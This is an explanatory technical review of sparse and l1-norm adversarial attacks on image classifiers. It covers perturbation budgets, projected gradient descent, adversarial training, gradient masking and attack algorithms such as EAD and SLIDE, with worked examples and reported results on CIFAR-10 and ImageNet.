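# Sparse and l1-Norm Adversarial Attacks and Their Use in Training Robust Classifiers

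## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to a picture, often too small for a person to see, can change the label an image classifier gives it. A sparse attack alters only a few of the numbers that make up the input, but may change them a great deal. An l1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to produce sparse alterations without requiring them. Researchers use both kinds of attack to test finished classifiers and in adversarial training, where a classifier trains on attacked inputs until it labels them correctly.

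Nearly all the experiments use images, most often from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The classifier therefore receives the image as a list of 3,072 numbers, or coordinates, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

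A classifier takes the coordinates of an image and returns a label. If it is a neural network, its layers first compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability. The computation depends on the network's weights (θ), the numbers that training adjusts.

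The loss used in training, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one per coordinate, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. The attacker can therefore raise the loss by slightly increasing coordinates with large positive entries and decreasing those with large negative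 entries.

The resulting list of changes, δ, is an adversarial perturbation if the network misclassifies x + δ. Every coordinate of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. This box constraint matters a good deal for sparse attacks, because their few changes are large enough to reach its limits.

### Threat models

A claim of robustness needs a threat model because no classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, such as replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, no experiment could properly contradict a claim of robustness.

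An attack is untargeted if it aims for any wrong label, and targeted if it aims for a particular one. A white-box attacker has the network and its weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and typically has to query the network and work from its answers, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

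An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a budget, which sets how the size of the perturbation δ is measured and how large it may be.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

For p of 1 or more, the p-norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit the largest single change comes to dominate, so the l∞ size is simply that largest change. The l0 size is the number of entries that are not zero. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves it where it was, but the literature calls it one.)

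A colour image of four pixels has twelve coordinates. One perturbation raises a single pixel's red value by 0.8, lowers its blue value by 0.4, and leaves the other ten coordinates unchanged. Another raises all twelve coordinates by 0.1.

| Size | Concentrated perturbation | Spread-out perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| l0, counting coordinates | 2 | 12 |
| l0, counting pixels | 1 | 4 |
| l1 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 |
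| l2 | √(0.64 + 0.16) ≈ 0.89 | √(12 × 0.01) ≈ 0.35 |
| l∞ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

An l∞ limit of 0.1 allows a perturbation that changes many pixels by at most 0.1 each, but not one that changes a single pixel by more than that. A limit of one changed pixel allows only the second. An l1 limit of 1.2 allows both, provided the absolute changes sum to at most 1.2, so an l1 attack may be sparse but need not be.

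The two l0 rows differ because each pixel has three coordinates, one per colour. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its colours differs. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) follows the same convention. A budget of 20 pixels then lets the attacker change up to 60 coordinates, so a reader comparing two papers that report "l0 = 20" should check whether each counts pixels or coordinates.

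Budgets in different norms are also on different scales. Common choices on CIFAR-10 are 12 for l1, 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l∞, according to *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021). The fraction 8/255 means a change of eight levels up or down on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

### Projected gradient descent

Given a budget, the attacker wants the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for it by repeating one update:

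$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \, s(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current altered image. The function s turns it into a direction in which to move, and α is the length of the step. The result may exceed the budget or leave the box, so the projection Π replaces it with the nearest point of S, the set of allowed perturbations. Then the loop starts again. (The attacker is climbing, not descending; the name comes from treating the attack as descent on the negative loss.)

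Under an l∞ budget, choosing the step direction and projecting the result are both easy. The function s keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every coordinate moves by the same amount, and the projection clips each coordinate separately. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. With these settings, a coordinate that begins at 0.98 and has a gradient that stays positive moves to 0.988, then 0.996, then 1.004. The projection sets it back to 1, the maximum pixel value, and it stays there, although the l∞ limit alone would have let it reach 1.011. Choosing the direction and projecting the result both take more care under l1 and pixel budgets.

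A network's loss surface has many local maxima, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this under l∞ budgets by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss values, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Under a pixel budget, however, the set of allowed perturbations is not convex, and Zhong and Liu report that plain PGD does get trapped.

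### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as a single problem. For N training images and their labels it reads

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

The inner maximum represents the attack. With the weights fixed, it selects the allowed perturbation δᵢ of image i that causes the largest loss. S(xᵢ) contains every perturbation that respects both the budget and the box constraint. The sum averages these worst losses over the training set. The outer minimum represents the training, which chooses weights that make this average small. If the minimum value were close to zero, no allowed perturbation of any training image would cause a large loss, whatever algorithm an attacker used to look for it.

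In practice, the two halves alternate. For each small batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then takes one training step on the attacked images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily. With seven attack steps before each training step, training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

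The weak point is the inner maximum, which no one can compute exactly for a large network. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, state that the trainer replaces the maximum with the loss at whatever point the attack finds. If the attack is weak, training solves an easier problem than the one in the formula. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained with a single large gradient step instead of PGD. The networks fitted the one-step examples but had no robustness against PGD. Later work calls this failure catastrophic overfitting.

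### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At an l∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Its accuracy was 64.2% under a black-box attack that used seven-step examples generated from an independently trained copy of the network.

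So one network has at least four robust accuracies at one budget. The lowest is the most informative, because each is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case perturbation. A stronger attack might still break an image that survives. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

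The bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner designed better attacks that succeeded on every image.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier finds such a proof. This is a lower bound on the share that withstand every allowed perturbation, because a verifier can fail on an image that is safe. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack breaks 40 of those, and a verifier certifies 20. The number that withstand every allowed perturbation is then between 20 and 50. Certificates would be preferable if they scaled, but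 the 2026 work still uses a seven-layer network, and the proofs cover only the images checked.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary (clean) images, so Carlini and colleagues insist on reporting clean accuracy next to robust accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models compared in *VanillaBench* (2026) have robust accuracies of 27 to 64% at l∞ 8/255 and clean accuracies of 82 to 94%. Robust models are still substantially less accurate on clean images when each is compared with an ordinarily trained model of the same design, except at l2 0.5, where some robust models match the ordinary ones.

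### Gradient masking

White-box attacks need gradients that lead to adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when the gradients fail to do this even though adversarial examples exist nearby. The classifier then appears robust when tested with PGD, but is not. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

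They also listed warning signs: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can; a single-step attack beats a multi-step one; or a larger budget does not bring more successes. Croce and Hein give an example of the first sign with l1 budgets. One published model had a clean accuracy of 79.4%, and three white-box attacks at l1 budget 12 reduced it only to between 72.6% and 78.9%. Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.2%.

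Adversarial training is less prone to masking than most defences, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the method of Mądry and colleagues. But masking can still occur. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together. The network appeared to resist gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%.

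### Why sparse changes need separate study

Most research on robustness uses l∞ or l2 budgets, but there is also a case for studying sparse changes, partly on principle. If an attacker repaints 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, 98% of the picture is unchanged, and Croce and Hein argue that a change of this kind should not alter the decision. This argument does not depend on the change being invisible, since the altered pixels are often easy to see. Similar changes can also occur physically. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, suggest raindrops glinting on a stop sign, and Zhong and Liu mention broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs. These examples should be treated with some caution, because Carlini and colleagues warn that mathematical budgets of this kind match real threats imperfectly.

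The more pressing reason is that training against l∞ attacks gives little protection against l1 and sparse attacks. Croce and Hein tested an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell from 88.7% on clean images to 4.9% under l1 attacks with a budget of 12. Zhong and Liu tested four l∞-trained models with clean accuracies of 84.6 to 92.4%, and found robust accuracies of only 5.3 to 6.7% at a budget of 20 pixels.

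The l∞ training never moved a single coordinate by more than 8/255, or about 0.03, whereas a sparse attack can move one by up to 1. Total perturbation size does not explain the models' failure, because a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on all 3,072 coordinates has an l1 size of about 96, eight times the l1 budget that defeats these models.

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a two-class problem in which they could prove that l∞ and l1 robustness conflict. Each input has one strong coordinate, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and a large number d of weak, noisy coordinates, whose means are shifted towards the label by a small amount η that shrinks like 1/√d. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate withstands any l∞ perturbation below 1, but an l1 budget of 2 is enough to flip that coordinate. A classifier that adds up the weak coordinates tolerates l1 perturbations of a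 size that grows like √d, but an l∞ budget of 2η is enough to reverse the sign of their means. With these two budgets, no classifier has an error below one half when averaged over the two attacks, and a classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves one half. The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10 images, where Tramèr and Boneh could train a single network against both l1 and l∞ attacks, usually with 5 to 10% additional error compared with networks trained against one attack alone.

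## What an l1 budget allows, and how it differs from a limit on changed pixels

An l1 budget of ε and the box constraint together allow the perturbations in the set

$$S(x) = \Big\{\delta : \; \sum_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i\Big\}.$$

The condition on the sum describes the l1 ball. For an image with only three coordinates, the ball is an octahedron centred on the image, and at each of its six corners the whole budget goes to raising or lowering one coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball has 6,144 corners. At the usual budget of 12, a corner would change one coordinate by 12, but the box allows a change of at most 1, so it cuts off every corner. Croce and Hein point out that earlier l1 versions of PGD computed their steps without accounting for the box. This mistake matters little under l2 and l∞ budgets, which are much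 smaller numbers, but a good deal under l1.

### The best perturbation for a linear loss

For a small change δ to the current image x, the loss is approximately L(x) + Σ wᵢδᵢ, where w is the gradient at x. PGD takes its step direction from this linear approximation, so the step depends on which allowed δ makes Σ wᵢδᵢ largest.

Without the box, the answer takes one line:

$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j| \sum_i |\delta_i| \;\le\; \varepsilon \max_j |w_j|.$$

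The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute gradient entry, moving it in the direction of that entry's sign. Under an l∞ budget, the largest possible rise is the budget times the sum of all the |wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by moving every coordinate.

The box limits how far each coordinate can move. The attacker raises coordinate i by at most 1 − xᵢ if wᵢ is positive, and lowers it by at most xᵢ if wᵢ is negative. Each unit of this change raises the linear loss by |wᵢ|, so the attacker should start with the largest |wᵢ|, move that coordinate as far as the box allows, and go on to the next largest until the budget runs out. The last coordinate gets whatever budget is left. Croce and Hein prove that this greedy rule is optimal. (Their proposition as printed has the ordering backwards, but the proof puts the largest entries first.)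 To see why, suppose a perturbation uses some budget on a coordinate with a small |wᵢ| while one with a larger |wᵢ| can still move. Shifting a little of the change to the second coordinate would raise the loss without using more budget, so the perturbation was not optimal.

Suppose an input x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) has gradient w = (5, 3, 1) and the attacker has an l1 budget of 0.5. The coordinates can rise by at most 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 before they reach 1. The best attack raises the first coordinate by 0.1 and uses the remaining 0.4 on the second. This change, (0.1, 0.4, 0), raises the linear loss by 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7.

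An attacker who ignored the box constraint would put the whole budget of 0.5 on the first coordinate and expect a rise of 2.5. Clipping the result to a valid image reduces the change to 0.1 and the rise to 0.5, leaving four fifths of the budget unused. If the first gradient entry were −5 instead, the coordinate could move by up to 0.9, and the single-coordinate step would be both valid and optimal.

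### How many coordinates the best step changes

Croce and Hein also calculated how many coordinates the greedy solution changes on random images, in which every coordinate is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. The room is then uniform between 0 and 1 as well, whatever the sign of the gradient. The attacker keeps adding coordinates until their rooms add up to ε, so the solution changes more than m coordinates exactly when m uniform draws sum to less than ε. For an image with d coordinates this gives

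$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^*\|_0 = \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P(U_1 + \dots + U_m < \varepsilon).$$

At ε = 12, the terms up to m = 12 all equal 1, because twelve or fewer draws cannot sum to more than 12. The terms then fall, reaching one half at m = 24, where the average sum is 12, and soon become negligible. They add up to about 24.7, or 0.8% of the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

A rough calculation gives the same number. The average room is 1/2, and the last coordinate's room exceeds the remaining budget by about 1/3 on average, so the attacker needs about (12 + 1/3) / (1/2) ≈ 24.7 coordinates. As a rule of thumb, the best step changes slightly more than 2ε coordinates.

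Real images are not uniform noise. For instance, a fully black coordinate can move by 1 or not at all, depending on the gradient's sign. The rule still seems to hold roughly in practice. Croce and Hein's attack, which adjusts how many coordinates it moves, ended with steps that moved around 2ε coordinates on average, though the number varied between classifiers.

This applies only to a single step. A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so later steps may change other coordinates, and the l1 budget allows the finished perturbation to change many more than 25 of them.

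### Converting between l1 size and changed pixels

Each of a pixel's three coordinates can change by at most 1, so changing k pixels gives a perturbation with an l1 size of at most 3k. A 20-pixel limit therefore allows an l1 size of up to 60, five times the usual l1 budget of 12. That l1 budget is enough to turn only four pixels from black to white. The largest possible change depends on the image, because a mid-grey pixel can change by at most 0.5 in each coordinate, or 1.5 in total. A budget of 12 is therefore enough to turn eight mid-grey pixels black or white. Spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates, the same budget would change each by 1/256, which is about one brightness level.

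| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | l1 size | Pixels changed | Within ε = 12? | Within k = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four black pixels turn white | 12 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 20 mid-grey pixels turn white | 30 | 20 | no | yes |
| 20 black pixels turn white | 60 | 20 | no | yes |
| Every coordinate moves by 1/256 | 12 | 1,024 | yes | no |

Any l1 budget above zero allows tiny changes to every pixel at once, so the l1 set fits inside the few-pixel set only if k covers the whole image. The few-pixel set fits inside the l1 set when ε is at least 3k. A classifier that withstood every l1 perturbation of size up to 12 would therefore also withstand every change of four pixels. It would have no such guarantee at 20 pixels, since changing 20 pixels as far as possible gives an l1 size of at least 30, with the minimum on a mid-grey image.

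Zhong and Liu tested two CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained against l1 attacks with a budget of 12. The models' clean accuracies were 80.7% and 76.2%. Against attacks that could change up to 20 pixels, their robust accuracies were 16.9% and 16.8%, a loss of more than three quarters of the correct answers. The l∞-trained models in the same test did worse, with robust accuracies of 5 to 7%.

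### Why the few-pixel set is not convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The l1 set is convex because it is the intersection of the ball and the box, which are both convex, but the few-pixel set is not. Suppose the limit is 20 pixels. If one perturbation changes 20 pixels in the sky and another changes 20 in the grass, the point halfway between them changes all 40, each by half as much, and breaks the limit.

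*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the few-pixel set as a union of flat pieces, one for every choice of k pixels. For 20 pixels out of 1,024, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ pieces. The hard part for the attacker is choosing a piece, because within each piece only the colours remain to be chosen, and the allowed colours form an ordinary box.

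They also worked out the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the few-pixel set. For a greyscale image it consists of the perturbations that stay in the box and satisfy

$$\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{r_i} \le k,$$

where rᵢ is the room that pixel i has in the direction of its change. The sum measures each change as a fraction of the largest possible one. On a mid-grey image every rᵢ is one half, so the hull is exactly an l1 ball of radius k/2 cut off by the box. On a black image the radius is k. This makes precise the common description of l1 as the convex stand-in for a pixel limit.

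An l1 budget approximates the hull less closely for colour images. The hull counts only the largest of a pixel's three fractions, whereas an l1 budget counts the changes to all three colour values. Under the hull, an attacker who has changed a pixel's red value can therefore change its green and blue values by the same fraction without adding to the total.

A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give that maximum for the few-pixel case. The attacker calculates how much the loss would rise if each pixel on its own moved as far as it could in the harmful direction, then picks the k pixels with the largest rises. If the example above is three greyscale pixels and k = 1, the possible rises are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The attacker turns the middle pixel white and gains 1.5. With an l1 budget of 0.5, the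 attacker gained 1.7 from the same total change by splitting it over two pixels.

An attacker with an l1 budget ranks pixels by the gain per unit of change, so the first pixel ranks highest because its gradient is steep. An attacker with a pixel limit ranks them by the gain from changing each one fully, and the same pixel ranks last because it has almost no room to change.

The same work also compares the hull with the set defined by the inequality alone, without the box. As the number of pixels grows with k fixed, the two sets have almost the same volume. Yet the maximum of a linear function is k times the single largest rise without the box, compared with the sum of the k largest rises for the hull. With k = 2 in the example, these maxima are 3.0 and 2.3. They differ because the box removes the corners, where a linear loss is highest. Using the hull's tighter bound made an exact verifier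 of few-pixel robustness 1.2 to 7.1 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

### Do l1 attacks need large changes?

The greedy solution shows why l1 attackers tend to concentrate the budget, though they don't have to. Zhong and Liu cite work by Jiang and colleagues in which a standard collection of l1 attacks fooled classifiers with non-sparse perturbations. SLIDE, an l1 attack that changes a small fixed share of the coordinates per step, could not find these perturbations. This shows that non-sparse l1 attacks exist, but it does not show how much an attacker loses without large changes to individual coordinates.

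In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single coordinate at c. A cap of 1 has no effect, because the box already rules out larger changes. They then tried six tighter caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255. A tight cap forces the attacker to spread the budget over more coordinates. With ε = 4, using the full budget requires changing at least 64 coordinates under a cap of 16/255, and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

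The attacks had to respect the cap during the search, so they projected the perturbation after each step. The projection shrinks every change towards zero by the same amount λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and clips the rest to the cap and the box. If clipping alone keeps the total within the budget ε, λ is zero. Otherwise, a bisection search finds the λ at which the total equals ε. This gives the nearest perturbation that satisfies the cap, the box and the budget. If the projection reduces the change to one coordinate, the attack can change others more in later steps.

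Shirian and colleagues attacked six ordinarily trained classifiers, two each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They ran three attacks on each, for 18 settings in total: SLIDE; l1-APGD, which is Croce and Hein's adaptive form of PGD; and FMN, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The budgets were 4 on the CIFAR sets (a third of the usual 12) and 20 on ImageNet. They measured an attack's success rate as the share of correctly classified images that it caused the classifier to misclassify. For each setting, they selected the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

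In all 18 settings they found such a cap at 32/255 or below. At the selected caps, the median share of success retained was 97%, the median reduction in the largest single change was 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled. Effective support is (Σ|δᵢ|)² / Σδᵢ², which equals m when m coordinates change by equal amounts. These are the results for l1-APGD:

| Classifier | ε | Success, no cap | Selected cap | Success at that cap |
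|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4 | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4 | 96.9% | 8/255 | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4 | 97.5% | 8/255 | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 4 | 97.4% | 2/255 | 98.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 20 | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 20 | 63.5% | 4/255 | 67.3% |

The selection rule guarantees at least 95%, so the 97% is less informative than the caps themselves. The median cap over the 18 settings is 8/255, the same as the largest change that the usual l∞ budget allows on CIFAR-10. However, requiring 99% of the uncapped success raises the median cap to 32/255.

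#### Ruling out simpler explanations

A capped perturbation might look less concentrated only because the attack used less of its l1 budget. To test this, Shirian and colleagues measured the l1 size of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that budget. For l1-APGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, adding the cap lowered the median largest change from 0.31 to 0.06 and raised the effective support from 37 to 90 coordinates. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, it lowered the largest change from 0.46 to 0.016 and raised the effective support from 215 to 1,770. The uncapped reruns succeeded on 99% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97% of the ImageNet ones, so for most images two very different perturbations of the same l1 size both worked.

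The capped perturbations were still concentrated on a few coordinates. On ImageNet, the 1% of coordinates that changed most accounted for 85% of the total change, compared with 97% without the cap. So an l1 attack can work without large changes to single coordinates, but this experiment provides no evidence that it can work without concentrating on a small part of the image.

They also tried running the uncapped attack and clipping its largest changes afterwards. On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255, l1-APGD succeeded on 46.7% when they clipped afterwards and on 92.2% when the attack respected the cap throughout. For FMN, the figures were 3.8% and 91.9%. Clipping removes part of the perturbation without letting the attack compensate elsewhere in the image. FMN's success rate probably drops more because its perturbations are only just large enough to fool the classifier. Judging by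 the clipped results alone, one would wrongly conclude that the attacks need large changes to individual pixels.

#### Adversarially trained classifiers

The results on adversarially trained classifiers are mixed. Against Croce and Hein's l1-trained CIFAR-10 model, l1-APGD succeeded on 8.65% of images without a cap and 8.35% with a cap of 32/255, so it kept 97% of its success. Both rates are low because the attack's budget of 4 is only a third of the budget used in training. Against a model trained on l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together, both l1-APGD and SLIDE needed a looser cap of 64/255. This cap lowered their largest change by only 9% and 1% respectively, so the largest changes were already close to 64/255 without it.

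The clearest exceptions were two l∞-trained transformers, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, l1-APGD's success rate fell below 95% of its uncapped value under every cap. l∞-trained models are vulnerable to large changes, which may explain the drop. But SLIDE kept its success rate against the same two models with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so this explanation is incomplete at best. The SLIDE comparisons are harder to interpret, though, because the capped runs used the exact projection and the uncapped runs used SLIDE's original projection.

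#### The limits of finite search

A perfect attack could never do better under a tighter cap, because every perturbation that satisfies a tight cap also satisfies a looser one, but real attacks sometimes did better. On the ImageNet ViT-B/16, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped attack must have missed many successful perturbations. The attack's 67.3% success rate at the selected cap is 106% of its uncapped rate, but only 85% of its best rate.

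Shirian and colleagues therefore say their percentages depend on the particular attack implementations, and they make no claim about the true worst case. They tested a longer search in one case, and it reduced the discrepancy. On 700 images with the ImageNet ResNet-50, the advantage of a 64/255 cap over no cap shrank from 4 percentage points with one run of l1-APGD to 2 points with five.

The CIFAR-10 results look more reliable because the uncapped l1-APGD and FMN attacks came within 3 percentage points of a much more compute-intensive collection of l1 attacks, and the share of success retained stayed at about 96% when both attacks had more computation.

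### Sparsity at other values of p

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested whether l1 budgets produce the sparsest perturbations. If so, sparsity should fall steadily as p rises from 1 to 2. They used nine networks and four image datasets, and varied p in steps of 0.05. For each combination, they set the budget so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its clean value, to make perturbations at different p comparable in effect. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, also used to measure income inequality, and the Hoyer measure, a rescaled ratio of l1 to l2 size. Both are high when a few values carry most of the total change.

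Sparsity had a local peak near p = 1.3, which was the highest value in the whole range on adversarially trained networks. Smoothness, the degree to which neighbouring pixels change alike, rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. The paper therefore recommends values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 for perturbations that are both sparse and smooth.

The peak is weak evidence against the l1 norm itself, because the attack algorithm changed along with p. Duhme and colleagues used l1-APGD at p = 1 and AFW, which adapts the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method and needs no projection, above 1. The budget hardly changes between p = 1 and p = 1.01, yet sparsity and smoothness both jumped. They name the difference between the algorithms as the main reason for the peak. They contradict themselves on which algorithm's attacks are sparser by the Gini and Hoyer measures, but l1-APGD changed more pixels than AFW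 for most networks. The sparsity of an l1 attack therefore depends on the search method as well as the budget.

They also found that, after adversarial training on attacks with p between 1 and 2, successful attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the entire image. They take this as a sign that such training works particularly well against sparse attacks. But part of the effect may come from the experiment's design. A more robust network needs a larger budget before its accuracy falls to a third, and the box forces a larger l1 budget to spread over more coordinates. The count of changed pixels also includes changes far too small to see.

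## Attacks that work within an l1 budget

The greedy rule is exact only for a linear loss, so attacks on real networks take many small steps. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose those steps and keep the result within the budget and the box.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, searches for the highest loss within a given budget ε. A minimum-norm attack has no budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An evaluator can still use it to test a classifier at ε = 12 by counting only perturbations of size 12 or less.

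### EAD: shrinking small changes to zero

EAD, short for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks", is a minimum-norm attack. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, started from an l2 attack by Carlini and Wagner and added an l1 term. The attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,f(x+\delta) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_i+\delta_i \le 1.$$

The function f measures how far the image is from being misclassified. In an untargeted attack it is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, and it stops falling once a wrong class leads by a chosen margin. The constant c sets the weight of misclassification against size, and the attack searches for a good value separately for each image. With β = 0 the problem is Carlini and Wagner's. ("Elastic net" is the statistical name for a mix of l1 and squared l2 penalties.)

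The l1 term needs special treatment because the slope of |δᵢ| jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so ordinary gradient steps tend to cross zero instead of stopping there. Chen and colleagues tried Carlini and Wagner's solver, which removes the box constraint by a change of variables, and found that changing β had little effect on the resulting examples.

They therefore used iterative shrinkage-thresholding. Each round takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, c·f plus the squared l2 size, which gives a provisional perturbation z. The attack then sets

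$$\delta_i \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i|-\beta,\,0)$$

and clips the image to the box. With β = 0.01, the value in Croce and Hein's tests, a provisional change of 0.05 becomes 0.04, and one of 0.008 becomes zero. A coordinate leaves its original value only if one gradient step pushes it by more than β, so coordinates with small gradients stay exactly where they were. (The textbook method shrinks by β times the step size. Chen and colleagues shrink by β itself, and since their steps start at 0.01, the l1 penalty is in effect much heavier than the formula suggests.)

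EAD uses momentum to speed up the search and keeps every successful image it finds. It then returns the one whose perturbation has the smallest l1 norm, or the smallest combination of l1 and l2. On MNIST, EAD examples built on an undefended network also fooled a defensively distilled one almost 99% of the time.

EAD is slow because its default search tries nine values of c, each of which needs a full run. When Croce and Hein timed attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps per run, EAD took 105 seconds and SLIDE took 25. This difference matters most in adversarial training, where the attack runs on every batch.

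### SLIDE: moving many coordinates at once

PGD is cheaper, but if it ignores the box, each steepest l1 step moves a single coordinate, so ten steps can change at most ten. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, the sparse l1 descent attack, to move a fixed share of the coordinates instead. Its update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\delta + \gamma\,\frac{e}{\|e\|_1}\Big), \qquad e_i = \begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| \text{ is among the largest entries}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

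where g is the gradient, γ the length of the step, and the update share s sets how many entries count as the largest. Dividing by the l1 size of e splits the step equally among the chosen coordinates. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 tests, s was 1% and γ was 3.06 at a budget of 12, so each step moved 31 coordinates by about 0.1, or 25 brightness levels. SLIDE also skips any coordinate that is already at 0 or 1 if its gradient points out of the box, since a move there would achieve nothing.

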